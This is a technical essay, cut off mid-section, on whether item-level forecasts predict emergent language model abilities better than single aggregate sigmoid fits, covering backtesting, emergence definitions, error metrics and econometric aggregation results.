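# Do item-level forecasts predict the emergence of language model abilities better than a single curve? The evidence from backtests

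## The two kinds of forecast and how to score them

Benchmark forecasting means predicting how well a future language model will score on a test, using only the scores of existing models. The test, or benchmark, is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a fixed way of marking the answers. MMLU, a benchmark used throughout this literature, has about 14,000 multiple-choice items on 57 subjects, including history and law. Scores on most benchmarks rise gradually as models get larger, but on some they stay near the level of guessing while models grow a hundredfold, then climb steeply. People most want to forecast these steep climbs, which are also the hardest to predict.

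An aggregate fit averages the items into one benchmark score and fits one curve to it. An item-level decomposition fits the items themselves, singly or in groups, and adds up the results. The decomposition keeps information that the average discards, but it requires more curves and uses noisier data. Which method forecasts better is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what one counts as the start of the climb in scores and how one scores a forecast that is slightly wrong.

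### Scores, compute and the dispute over emergence

Forecasters usually measure a model's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train it. The standard estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Meta's Llama-2-7B, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, used about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Because training compute varies across models by many powers of ten, the horizontal axis is almost always x = log10 C. One unit on this axis is a factor of ten in compute, and a doubling is about 0.3 units.

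The vertical axis is usually accuracy, the share of items a model gets right. Its floor is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options and zero when the model must write out an answer it has no realistic chance of guessing. Accuracy counts each item as either right or wrong, while a continuous metric changes gradually. Examples include the probability the model assigns to the right option and the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth.

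The claim that some abilities "emerge" dates from 2022, when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero as training compute grew by several powers of ten, then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23 FLOP. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did not beat guessing at any size, but Google's PaLM did at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

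A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed the jump to how answers were scored. If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, its chance of getting every token right in an L-token answer is p^L. With L = 5, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises accuracy from 3% to 33% to 77%, so a steady gain per token looks like a jump. When they rescored the same GPT-3 arithmetic outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the jump disappeared. When they kept accuracy as the metric but generated many more test problems, even the small models scored above chance. Two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large crowd-sourced collection of tasks.

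Switching to a continuous metric does not always remove a sudden jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a tipping point on MMLU whether performance is measured by accuracy, the probability of the right answer or the Brier score. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) found that a continuous metric smoothed the rise on a Persian question-answering task but left a sharp one on MMLU and on arithmetic. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differ only in their random seed and found that, on an addition task, the runs still fall into two clusters when the score is continuous. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics remove some jumps but not others.

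A forecaster can stay fairly neutral here, because predicting when a model will solve a task requires predicting its accuracy. A smooth metric helps only if it can be reliably converted to accuracy. Wei and colleagues had themselves checked six BIG-Bench tasks and found that the models' loss (their error in predicting the correct text) improved while accuracy stayed at chance. They also noted that they could not tell from this at what scale accuracy would improve.

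### One curve or many

The usual aggregate fit is an S-shaped curve, the aggregate sigmoid:

A(x) = g + (u − g) / (1 + exp(−a(x − m)))

Here A(x) is the benchmark score at log compute x, g is the floor and u is the ceiling. The midpoint m is the log compute at which the score is halfway between g and u, and the slope a sets how abruptly the score rises. With a = 6, the score rises from 10% to 90% of its range over 0.73 units of log compute, which is about a fivefold increase in compute. With a = 2, the same rise takes about a 160-fold increase.

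Few forecasters fit all four numbers freely. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, fix the floor at zero and, for nearly all their benchmarks, the ceiling at 100%, so they fit only the slope and midpoint. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, let the floor vary between zero and 20%, and in most of their experiments the best-fitting floor was zero.

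The variable on the horizontal axis can change too. Both groups also try two-step forecasts, which first predict a general capability score and then use it as the input to the sigmoid. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses a conventional baseline that predicts loss from compute, then benchmark score from loss. All of these are still aggregate fits, because they use one benchmark score per model.

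Item-level decomposition comes in three forms. In the coarsest, the forecaster sorts items by how well the smaller models did on them, divides the sorted list into a few difficulty groups, fits a curve to each group's average score and combines the curves. Wu and Lo use this method. They group items because scores on individual questions are very noisy.

Single-item forecasts fit a separate curve A_j(x) to each item j, despite the noise in item-level data. The benchmark forecast is the plain average of the N curves, (1/N) Σ A_j(x). The number of parameters grows with the number of items, and each curve is fitted to only one observation per model.

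Item response models, which psychologists developed for human examinations, sit between the two. They give every model one ability θ and every item a difficulty z and a discrimination d, where d is how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers. The probability that a model answers item j correctly is then

P_j = 1 / (1 + exp(−d_j(θ − z_j)))

Truong and colleagues turn this into a forecast by assuming that ability rises linearly with log compute, θ = kx + c, and averaging P_j over the items. For M models and N items, the number of quantities to estimate grows with M + N, whereas estimating every model-item pair separately would require about M × N. This saving depends on assuming that one ability number per model is enough and that items keep their order of difficulty as models grow. If small models are good at one sort of question and large models at another, that assumption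 is false and the forecast may be wrong.

### What counts as a backtest

A backtest checks a forecasting method against past results. The forecaster fits the method only to models below a cutoff in training compute or before a cutoff date, then forecasts the performance of the held-out models. The extrapolation distance is the gap in training compute between the largest fitted model and the target model, measured in factors of ten.

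Ruan and colleagues split their models by compute, at the level of Llama-2-7B, which gave them 47 models to fit and 30 to forecast. Pimpale and colleagues split theirs by release date. They divided 38 models into four batches from oldest to newest, then forecast each later batch by fitting all the earlier ones.

A cut by date mimics a real forecaster's position more closely than a cut by compute, which can put a small model released late among the fitted models and a large one released earlier among the targets.

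Leakage, where a forecast uses information that did not exist before the held-out models did, is always a risk. Some leaks are easy to prevent. Ruan's group computed their capability scores from the fitted models alone, and Pimpale's group did the same for each batch. Other leaks come from the study's design, as when a researcher chooses the cut point, functional form or benchmark after seeing the whole curve. Wu and Lo, for example, set their threshold by eye.

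A good fit to known data is much weaker evidence than a backtest, because very different forecasts can fit the same data. Consider two sigmoids with a zero floor and a 100% ceiling, one with slope 6 and midpoint 23, the other with slope 4 and midpoint 23.5. Up to 10^22 FLOP they never differ by more than a few hundredths of a percentage point, which is too small to detect on a benchmark of ordinary size. At 10^23 FLOP the first is at 50% and the second at 12%. Data from below the rise fit both curves equally well, so the quality of the fit can't show which one is right.

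Interpolation can mislead in a similar way. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, collected about 56,000 results from BIG-Bench, hid a random share of them and trained a small neural network to predict the hidden results. It explained over 95% of the variance, and did almost as well on tasks from the 2022 list of emergent abilities as on the rest (94% against 95%). But a random split leaves related results in the training data, including those from larger models, sister models and the same model with a slightly different prompt. Ye and colleagues suspect that their network learned about the jumps from these related results. When they withheld whole model families together with whole tasks, the variance explained dropped to 86%, even though the training data still included large models from other families.

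The strictest test is to publish a forecast before the target model exists, as Ruan's group did in May 2024, because hindsight then can't influence the choices behind it. Such forecasts are rare, so most of the evidence comes from backtests.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) separates forecasts made after a benchmark has begun to rise, which can be very accurate, from forecasts made while every available model is still at chance. Fitting only the models below a cut point in compute does not guarantee that they are all at chance. On two arithmetic tasks, Ruan's group found that their usual cut point left many nearly perfect models among the fitted ones, so they lowered it to a quarter of its value. A backtest with a few half-successful models below the cut point is a legitimate test of extrapolation, but a poor test of whether anyone could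 have predicted the rise before it began.

### Where the rise begins

To judge whether a forecast was early or late, we need an emergence point, the training compute at which the score starts to rise steeply. Researchers haven't agreed on one definition. Some pick the point by eye. Others use the compute at which the score is first reliably above the floor, the compute at which it crosses a fixed value, or the midpoint of a fitted curve.

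These rules give different results when applied to the same curve. The table uses a sigmoid with floor zero, ceiling 100%, slope 6 and midpoint 23. "Reliably above the floor" means that a model has a 95% chance of getting at least one item right.

| Rule | Log10 compute | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| First score reliably above the floor, 1,000 items | 22.03 | 1.1 × 10^22 |
| First score reliably above the floor, 100 items | 22.42 | 2.6 × 10^22 |
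| By eye, for a reader who notices the rise at 5% | 22.51 | 3.2 × 10^22 |
| By eye, for a reader who notices it at 20% | 22.77 | 5.9 × 10^22 |
| Midpoint of the fitted curve | 23.00 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Crossing of a fixed score of 90% | 23.37 | 2.3 × 10^23 |

From top to bottom that is a factor of about twenty, with nothing about the models changed.

Each rule has weaknesses. Judging emergence by eye is hard to reproduce and requires the complete curve. The point where a model first scores above the floor depends on the length of the test, because a longer test can detect a lower score. This is why Schaeffer found that small GPT-3 models that had appeared to score zero did not. That point also depends on which models exist. The 2022 list puts the emergence of Word in Context at PaLM's 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but the next smaller PaLM model used about 3 × 10^23, so the ability could have appeared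 anywhere between the two, a range of nearly a factor of ten.

A fixed score is clear and often what a user cares about. Pimpale's group, for instance, forecast when AI agents will solve 90% of the problems in a software-engineering benchmark. But a high fixed score marks the end of the rise rather than its start. The midpoint uses all the data and is fairly stable once the curve has levelled off, but before that it depends heavily on the assumed ceiling.

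Snell and colleagues use a relative of the midpoint rule, fitting a flat line that turns into a sloping one and taking the elbow as the emergence point. On the example curve, the tangent at the midpoint meets the floor at m − 2/a, or 22.67, which gives a rough idea of where such an elbow falls. They put loss rather than compute on the horizontal axis because the compute at which an ability emerges varies between model families. Two series of OpenLLaMA models that differ only in their training text began to rise at different points on MMLU, and the arithmetic jumps of GPT-3 and LaMDA lie a factor of five apart in compute. A forecast that pools model families on a compute axis includes this scatter, so its timing is unlikely to be much more precise than the scatter allows.

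The choice of rule matters less if the same rule locates both the forecast rise and the actual one, and not at all if the forecast curve is the true curve shifted sideways. It still matters if the forecast has the wrong slope. For example, a forecast with slope 3 and the correct midpoint of 23 has no error under the midpoint rule, but it is half a step early, a factor of three in compute, under a rule that uses a fixed score of 5%.

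The choice of models can also affect which benchmarks count as emergent. BIG-Bench's emergence score, which Schaeffer and colleagues use too, divides the total range of the scores by the typical change from one model to the next (the square root of the median squared change). A high value is meant to identify a curve that is flat except for one leap. For the example curve, the emergence score is 2 with models at every full power of ten from 10^21 to 10^24, and 22 when models halfway between them are added.

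### Timing error, level error and the trivial forecasts

The timing error is the gap between the forecast and actual emergence points, measured in factors of ten of compute. The level error is the gap between the forecast and actual scores at a given compute, measured in percentage points. On a steep curve, a small timing error can produce a very large level error.

Suppose a forecaster gets everything about the example curve right except the midpoint, which is too late by a factor of two in compute, or 0.3 on the log scale.

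| Training compute (FLOP) | Actual score | Forecast score | Level error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2 |
| 10^22.5 | 4.7% | 0.8% | 3.9 |
| 10^23 (true midpoint) | 50.0% | 14.2% | 35.8 |
| 10^23.5 | 95.3% | 76.9% | 18.4 |
| 10^24 | 99.8% | 98.5% | 1.2 |

The error is about 36 points at the true midpoint and close to zero on either plateau. In general, a timing error of δ produces a level error of ((u − g)/2) · tanh(aδ/2) at the midpoint, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 for positive values. With a gentler curve, a = 2, the same factor-of-two miss would produce an error of 15 points. A forecast that misses by a factor of two might be excellent for a developer planning the next training run, but predicting 14% in place of 50% is a serious mistake for someone who has to say whether the next model will have a dangerous ability.

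Most backtests report level error averaged over all the held-out models, so the result depends on where those models fall on the compute scale. Suppose ten models are held out, one at 10^23 FLOP and nine at 10^24. The late forecast then has a mean absolute error of only 4.7 points, although it was wrong by 36 points on the one model that was in the middle of its rise. Root mean square error gives more weight to large misses and comes to 11.4 points for the same ten forecasts, but it still combines the large miss with the nine small ones. The best method in Pimpale's backtest has a root mean square error of about 8 points over six benchmarks, which is equally consistent with errors of 8 points everywhere and with forecasts that are nearly exact most of the time and occasionally far out.

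Timing error avoids this. Snell's group use it to score their forecasts, counting a prediction as a success if it falls within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true elbow. But timing error can be measured only where performance rises, and the larger models' performance did rise on all four of their test benchmarks. On those benchmarks, a method that predicted an imminent rise whenever performance was flat might be scored as too early, but never as predicting a rise that didn't happen.

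A backtest should count both misses and false alarms over a stated range of compute. A miss is a rise within the range that the forecaster did not predict, and a false alarm is a predicted rise that does not occur within it. On Word in Context, anyone who expected the largest GPT-3 to beat guessing would have raised a false alarm, and anyone who concluded from GPT-3 that scale would never help would have missed the improvement with PaLM. Wei and colleagues count dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models stayed at chance. A study that includes only benchmarks with a known jump leaves out all such tasks, which makes any method biased towards predicting jumps look better.

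The last requirement is a "no change" baseline, which forecasts that every held-out model will score the same as the largest fitted model. This baseline is hard to beat just above the cut point. On the example curve, with a cut point at 10^22 FLOP and held-out models up to 10^22.4, its error never exceeds 2.5 points, even though the score grows tenfold, from 0.25% to 2.7%. An average error of 2 points over that range is therefore almost no evidence that a sigmoid or an item-level method forecasts well. At 10^23 FLOP the baseline is wrong by almost 50 points, so a forecaster who is wrong by 20 points there has learned something from the smaller models.

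## When splitting a benchmark into items can help

The argument for splitting a benchmark into items depends on four claims. First, accuracy rises at different points and rates on different items. Second, the average therefore need not follow the S-shaped curve that an aggregate fit assumes. Third, the smaller models' answers already show these differences. Fourth, each item, or group of items, stays on the same curve above the cut point as below it. The argument can fail at any of them. The first claim is the easiest to establish, but on its own it gives no reason to expect a better forecast.

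### Do items scale differently?

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, report that performance on individual items begins to rise at different amounts of compute, rises at different speeds and levels off at different heights. Their curves for three groups of items from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, look quite different. They conclude that no single formula can fit the whole benchmark.

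Some of the variety in plots like this can come from the sorting itself. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 identical items, and each of five small models has a 20% chance of getting any one of them right. If each model answers once, about 330 items will have no right answers and about 58 will have three or more. A forecaster who sorts by score will find a hard group at 0% and an easy group above 60%, but a sixth model of the same ability will score about 20% on both. To avoid this, the forecaster can sort on one set of answers and fit on another, or collect many answers per item. With 100 answers per item, the standard error of a 20% success rate is only 4 points, so chance produces much smaller differences between groups.

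Differences in difficulty between questions matter here only if they make the average score deviate from the curve the forecaster would have fitted anyway, and in one important case they don't.

### When the average is itself a sigmoid

Suppose a model with log compute x gets an item of difficulty b right with probability Φ(a(x − b)), where b is on the same scale as x. Φ is the cumulative normal (probit) curve, which looks much like the logistic curve. All items share the slope a, and their difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s.

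One can picture each attempt as a draw of a standard normal random number Z, with success whenever Z is below a(x − b), which is the same as Z + ab being below ax. Z + ab is the sum of two independent normal variables, so it is normal too, with mean am and variance 1 + a²s². The share of items a model gets right is therefore

A(x) = Pr(Z + ab < ax) = Φ( a(x − m) / √(1 + a²s²) )

The benchmark average follows the same type of curve as the individual items, with the same midpoint as the typical item but a gentler slope. With a = 2 and s = 1, accuracy on a single item rises from 10% to 90% over about 1.3 orders of magnitude of compute, while the benchmark average takes about 2.9 to rise by the same amount.

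Here the single curve is exactly right, even though the items differ a great deal. It has two parameters, a midpoint and a slope. Splitting the items into five difficulty groups can only add error, because it takes ten parameters to describe the same thing and the curve for each group is slightly wrong. A slice of a normal distribution is not normal, so the average within a group doesn't quite follow Φ.

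With 1,000 items, the average at the midpoint typically differs from the formula by about one percentage point, so having finitely many items makes little difference. Logistic items behave similarly, since a logistic curve with its slope multiplied by 1.7 stays within one percentage point of the normal curve everywhere. But one percentage point is a lot at the bottom of the curve, where the matching logistic is at 0.6% when the normal curve is at 0.13%. Anyone forecasting from the bottom of the rise therefore has to consider which family of curves to use, whether or not they split the benchmark.

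The result fails when the difficulties are far from normal, when slopes vary systematically with difficulty, or when some items have lower ceilings. The difficulties must be fairly lumpy to produce a visible pause in the average. Two equal groups of logistic items with slope a produce a pause only if their midpoints are more than 2.63/a apart. For a slope of 2, the gap must exceed 1.3 on the log scale, or about a twentyfold difference in compute.

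Xu and colleagues give another reason, based on loss, why the average might follow a different curve from the individual items. If a model's loss on the right answer is L, it produces that answer with probability exp(−L). If two items have losses of 1 and 5, the model solves the first 37% of the time and the second 0.7%, for an average of 19%, but plugging the average loss of 3 into the formula gives 5%. When the losses have a small spread σ around their mean μ, the gap is roughly exp(−μ)σ²/2. (Their theorem has σ²/2μ, which appears to be a mistake, since they put the mean and variance of the losses into a formula meant for the mean and variance of the success probabilities.) Grouping items with similar losses shrinks the gap. This is a good argument against using that formula to convert average loss into average accuracy, but not against fitting a sigmoid directly to accuracy, which doesn't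 use the average loss.

### Fits that splitting cannot change

For one common kind of fit, splitting makes no difference at all, whatever the items look like. Suppose a forecaster divides the items into K groups of equal size and fits a polynomial of degree d to each group's scores by ordinary least squares, using the same M models every time. Let X be the matrix whose rows are (1, x, x², …, x^d), one row per model, and let y_k be the list of group k's scores. The fitted coefficients for group k are

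β_k = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ y_k

The matrix in front of y_k is the same for every group. Averaging the coefficients therefore gives

(1/K) Σ β_k = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ ((1/K) Σ y_k)

and the right-hand side is what the forecaster gets by fitting the polynomial to the benchmark average. The two forecasts agree at every value of x. If the groups differ in size, the same holds once the forecaster weights each by its number of items.

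A small example shows when the identity holds and when it fails. Three models at x = 1, 2 and 3 score 20%, 50% and 80% on an easy group of items, and 0%, 0% and 10% on a hard group of the same size. Straight lines fitted to each group forecast 110% and 13.3% at x = 4, which average to 61.7%. The benchmark averages are 10%, 25% and 45%, and a straight line through them also forecasts 61.7%. But no score can exceed 100%, and capping the easy group's forecast there lowers the combined forecast to 56.7%. Splitting the benchmark let the forecaster correct an impossible score that was hidden in the 61.7% average.

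With polynomial fits, then, splitting can improve the forecast only by treating the groups differently, through a different degree, different weights on the models, a cap, or the omission of a group. This is why the polynomial degrees that Wu and Lo choose for their groups matter so much. The identity doesn't hold for sigmoid fits because their parameters aren't linear in the scores. Splitting will usually change a sigmoid forecast, but not necessarily for the better.

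### A benchmark with two kinds of item

Splitting helps most when the items fall into separate clumps of difficulty and the cut point lies between them. Suppose a benchmark has 30 easy items with midpoints at x = 1 and 70 hard items with midpoints at x = 4, where x is the base-10 logarithm of compute relative to a reference model. Every item follows a logistic curve with slope 2, a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. The forecaster has six models, at x = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5.

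| x | Easy items | Hard items | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.2% | 15.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.8% | 27.7% |
| 2.5 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 31.9% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 11.9% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 64.9% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 88.1% | 91.6% |

The average score is rising more slowly by the cut point. A sigmoid with a zero floor and a free ceiling fits the six averages to within about half a point, well inside the sampling noise for a test of 100 items, with an estimated ceiling of 34.5%. Scores on the easy items are levelling off, and the forecaster has mistaken this for the ceiling of the whole benchmark. The forecast for x = 4 is therefore 34%, while the actual score is 65%.

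The hard items give a different forecast on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, where a logistic curve becomes a straight line. Their log-odds rise from −4 at x = 2 to −3 at x = 2.5, a slope of 2. Extending that line gives log-odds of zero, or a probability of 50%, at x = 4, which is exactly where the hard items reach 50%.

The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the split forecast assumes a ceiling of 100%, while the single curve's ceiling is fitted to the data. If the single curve also gets a ceiling of 100%, it forecasts about 63% at x = 4, an error of only 2 points. That is partly luck, because the fitted slope of 0.78 is too gentle for the second rise, which makes the forecast about 6 points too high at x = 3 and 13 points too low at x = 5. But the fitted ceiling caused most of the original large error at x = 4, and the forecaster could have fixed that without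 item-level data.

### What splitting buys and what better measurement buys

All of this assumes that the forecaster knows the success rates exactly, but in practice a model usually answers each item only once. A model at x = 2 would then get an average of 1.3 of the 70 hard items right, and a model at x = 2.5 would get 3.3. The smaller model would get none right more than a quarter of the time, and its log-odds would then be undefined.

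The variance of an estimated log-odds is about 1/(np(1 − p)) for n answers with success rate p, which is 0.81 for one model and 0.32 for the other. The estimated slope between them is 2, with a standard error of √(0.81 + 0.32)/0.5, or about 2.1. A slope of zero, which would mean that the success rate on the hard items never rises, is therefore within one standard error of the estimate. If each model answers every item 100 times, the sampling part of the standard error falls by a factor of ten, to about 0.2. Changing the slope by one standard error in either direction then puts the midpoint between about 3.9 and 4.2, if the log-odds at x = 2.5 is held fixed.

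Using all six models reduces the standard error with single answers from 2.1 to about 0.95 in theory, although the four smallest together would be expected to give less than one right answer on the hard items. The table uses all six, and its ranges cover roughly one standard error either way, counting only the error from sampling answers.

| Forecast | Answers per item | x = 4 (actual 65%) | x = 5 (actual 92%) |
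|---|---|---|---|
| One curve, free ceiling | 1 | 30–39% | 30–39% |
| One curve, free ceiling | 100 | about 34% | about 34% |
| One curve, ceiling 100% | 1 | 58–67% | 74–83% |
| One curve, ceiling 100% | 100 | about 63% | about 79% |
| Two groups, ceilings 100% | 1 | 40–90% | 53–99% |
| Two groups, ceilings 100% | 100 | 62–68% | 89–93% |

Better measurement alone makes the single curve's forecast more consistent but no more accurate. Splitting alone may even make the forecast worse. With one answer per item, the single curve with a fixed ceiling is a far safer forecast at x = 4 than the two-group forecast, even though only the two-group forecast has the right form. Splitting and collecting 100 answers per item together reduce the error at x = 5 to a couple of points. Even then, the split forecast has no clear advantage at x = 4, where the single curve is off by only 2 points by luck.

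A backtest that compares a split forecast using 100 answers per item with an aggregate fit using one answer per item can't show how much splitting contributed, because the number of answers differs too. The backtest also needs to include a split forecast using one answer per item and an aggregate fit using 100.

With perfect data, a forecaster could get the same result by fitting a more flexible curve, such as the sum of two sigmoids, to the average. This is harder with noisy data, because the hard items contribute only 1.3 points to the average at x = 2, while the sampling noise from the 30 easy items is 1.8 points with one answer per item. Separating the items removes that noise from the estimate of the hard group's curve. This advantage does not depend on the shape of the curve.

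Repeated answers don't reduce variation between training runs or between checkpoints of the same run, which is why Xu's group, who take 100 answers per item, also average over neighbouring checkpoints. The example also assumes the forecaster already knows the correct two groups. Anyone who had to find them from single answers would face the sorting problem described earlier.

### Items at the floor

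A split forecast needs at least some items to have risen above the floor. If an item's true success rate is at the floor for every language model used in the fit, its scores can't show whether that rate will rise with the next model or never rise.

A measured score of zero sets a lower limit on the compute at which an item will rise, but no upper limit. If the largest fitted model fails an item 100 times out of 100, its success rate is probably below 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). For a logistic item with slope 2, that puts the midpoint at least 1.7 factors of ten (about 50-fold) above the model's compute. For an item with slope 6, the midpoint could be as little as 0.6 factors of ten (less than fourfold) above it. Xu and colleagues remove items that all their small models fail 100 times, arguing that no one can estimate from such a record when the item will rise. Any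 forecast for those items must then rely on something other than their own scores.

On multiple-choice tests, a model that can't solve the items may still consistently pick option B, so it gets every item whose answer is B right and the rest wrong. Asking it each question 100 times measures this bias precisely but doesn't show whether the model has begun to learn the material.

Even when a model's average score is barely above zero, item-level data can show whether its successes are concentrated on a few easy items or spread across the benchmark. Suppose a model scores 0.6% on a test of 1,000 items with no chance of guessing correctly. It might have a 30% success rate on 20 easy items and no chance on the rest, or a 0.6% success rate on all 1,000. The second case suggests that success rates are about to rise across the whole benchmark, while the first gives almost no information about the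 other 980 items. Telling them apart takes a second round of answers, since either case gives about six right answers in one round. The model would be expected to repeat about two of its six successes if they came from the 20 easy items, and almost none if its success rate were 0.6% on every item.

### Whether the curves continue

The two-group forecast also depended on the hard items staying on the same logistic curve above the cut point, which the data below it cannot guarantee. Suppose models can never score more than 60% on the hard group, perhaps because the answer key is wrong for the other 40%. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 60%, a slope of 2.04 and a midpoint of 3.70 passes through the same two scores at x = 2 and x = 2.5 as the original. With this curve, the benchmark score is 57% instead of 65% at x = 4, and 72% instead of 99% at x = 6.

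Splitting a benchmark moves the problem of the unknown ceiling to the hard group of items, which has even less data for estimating it. Forecasters can fit a ceiling for each group, as Xu and colleagues do, but they then have to estimate each additional ceiling from the low end of a curve.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) provides a comparison in which the formula for extrapolating is known. It forecasts how many problems a fixed model will solve at least once in k attempts, from the results of far fewer attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The usual method ignores the individual problems and fits a power law to the benchmark-wide results at small k.

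They point out that this can fit the wrong part of the curve. For instance, suppose the unsolved share after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.1. The first term is larger initially, but the second overtakes it as k grows. A power law through the values at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts that 0.24% of problems will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the formula gives 2.6%, more than ten times as many. This is the same problem as in the two-group benchmark, with attempts in place of compute.

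They instead estimate the distribution of success rates across problems, using a two-parameter beta distribution, and apply the formula to the whole distribution. They checked the forecasts against 10,000 attempts per problem and found them at least as accurate as the older methods in every setting they tried. They also propose making more of the attempts on the hardest problems, since these determine the result at large k. On their real datasets, however, they found the benefit difficult to isolate.

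This is good evidence that item-level information can improve an extrapolation, but it comes from a favourable case. The formula for k attempts follows from probability theory if the attempts are independent. There is no comparable formula for how a model's success rate on an item changes when training compute increases tenfold. The method also adds only two parameters in total, not two per problem.

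### What economists found about totals and parts

Economists have faced the same choice for decades, between modeling a national total directly and modeling the firms or industries that make it up. In 1960 Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches published calculations suggesting that a single equation for the total was not necessarily worse than separate equations for the parts. Zellner (2009), in *On the questionable virtue of aggregation*, quotes Robert Solow's remark that their article went against the profession's deep-seated prejudice in favor of disaggregation.

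Part of the explanation is what Grunfeld and Griliches called synchronization. When the explanatory variables of different firms move together, their common movement adds up in the total, while the firms' individual disturbances partly cancel. Welsch and Kuh (1974), in *The Variances of Regression Coefficient Estimates Using Aggregate Data*, worked out when this makes coefficients estimated from totals more precise. Their variance shrinks as more firms are added, provided that the firms' explanatory variables are positively correlated on average and no firm makes up too large a share of the total. Welsch and Kuh mainly compared the total with a small sample of the firms. They write that aggregation has little appeal by this measure if nearly all the individual data are available.

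Benchmarks are an extreme case of synchronization because all the items on a test share one explanatory variable, the model's compute, whereas each firm has its own explanatory variables. The least-squares identity holds because the items share this variable. Sharing it also removes one of the main reasons economists want individual data, which is that totals discard the differences between firms' circumstances.

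Noise in the individual data can also create false differences. Pakes (1979), in *Aggregation Effects and Panel Data Estimation Problems*, studied why research spending seemed to have different determinants within industries than between them. He found that measurement errors can produce the same pattern as a real aggregation effect of the kind Grunfeld and Griliches had noted.

Pesaran, Pierse and Kumar (1989), in *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models*, extended the Grunfeld–Griliches criterion for choosing between a single equation for the total and separate equations for its parts, and applied it to employment in 40 British industries. They firmly rejected "perfect aggregation", the hypothesis that adding the industries up loses nothing. The criterion slightly favoured the single equation for the 23 manufacturing industries, but strongly favoured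 separate equations for all 40. This suggests that the manufacturing industries were alike enough for one equation to work, but the full set was not. The manufacturing result also shows that separate equations do not always predict the total better, even when the parts differ detectably.

A forecast that ignores real differences can do better because no forecaster knows the process that generates the data. Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, start from the textbook result that a forecaster who did know it would do better by adding up forecasts of the parts than by forecasting the total from its own past. In practice, the forecaster has to choose a form for each part's equation and estimate its coefficients, and both steps introduce errors.

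If the forecasts for ten equal groups each have an independent error of about 5 points, the errors partly cancel and the average is off by about 1.6 points. If all ten are 5 points too high because they share the same wrong assumption about ceilings, the average is also 5 points too high. The single equation is biased because it ignores the differences between groups, but it has fewer coefficients to get wrong. Splitting lowers the mean squared error only if it reduces the squared bias by more than it increases the variance. In the two-group example with one answer per item, it does not do so at x = 4.

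Hendry and Hubrich also note in the 2006 paper that forecasting the total directly could well be more accurate if the parts' coefficients and weights shift more than the total's coefficients. They give such shifts less importance in their 2011 paper, *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*. In that analysis, shifts at the time of forecasting change how accurate all the methods are but not which one is better, and the differences between methods come from misspecified equations and estimation error.

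They recommend a third approach, which keeps one equation for the total and includes the parts as explanatory variables. In principle this loses nothing compared with adding up separate forecasts, since it uses the same information. Including the parts improved accuracy in their simulations and in forecasts of US inflation before and after 1984, but they also find that it helps to select a few variables or compress them into a few summary measures. In a European Central Bank working paper, Bermingham (2011) describes the general view that whether to forecast a total directly or add up forecasts of its parts is an empirical question, and complains that the results often go unexplained.

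For a benchmark, the third approach might mean forecasting the average from compute and one extra number, such as the current score on the hardest items that are measurably above the floor. The forecast would need to be limited to one or two such numbers, because there may be only six models from which to estimate the extra coefficients, whereas an inflation forecaster has a long run of past months.

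## Forecasting from models below the emergence point: the difficulty-group test

Adding up separate forecasts is riskiest when every available model still scores near the floor, and Wu and Lo (ICLR 2025) tested it under that condition. Their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, is fitted only to models below the emergence point, and they compared its forecasts with those of an aggregate sigmoid.

### From item scores to a forecast

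Wu and Lo use data from 56 language models and measure compute on a log10 scale in units of 10^21 FLOP. Their cut point for MMLU is 1.5, or about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Their other cut points are 1.8 and 2.3, or about 6 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Accuracy gives little information about models that are all guessing, so they use a continuous metric, the Target-Conditioned Brier score. If p is the probability a model gives to the right answer, its penalty on that item is

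(1 − p)²

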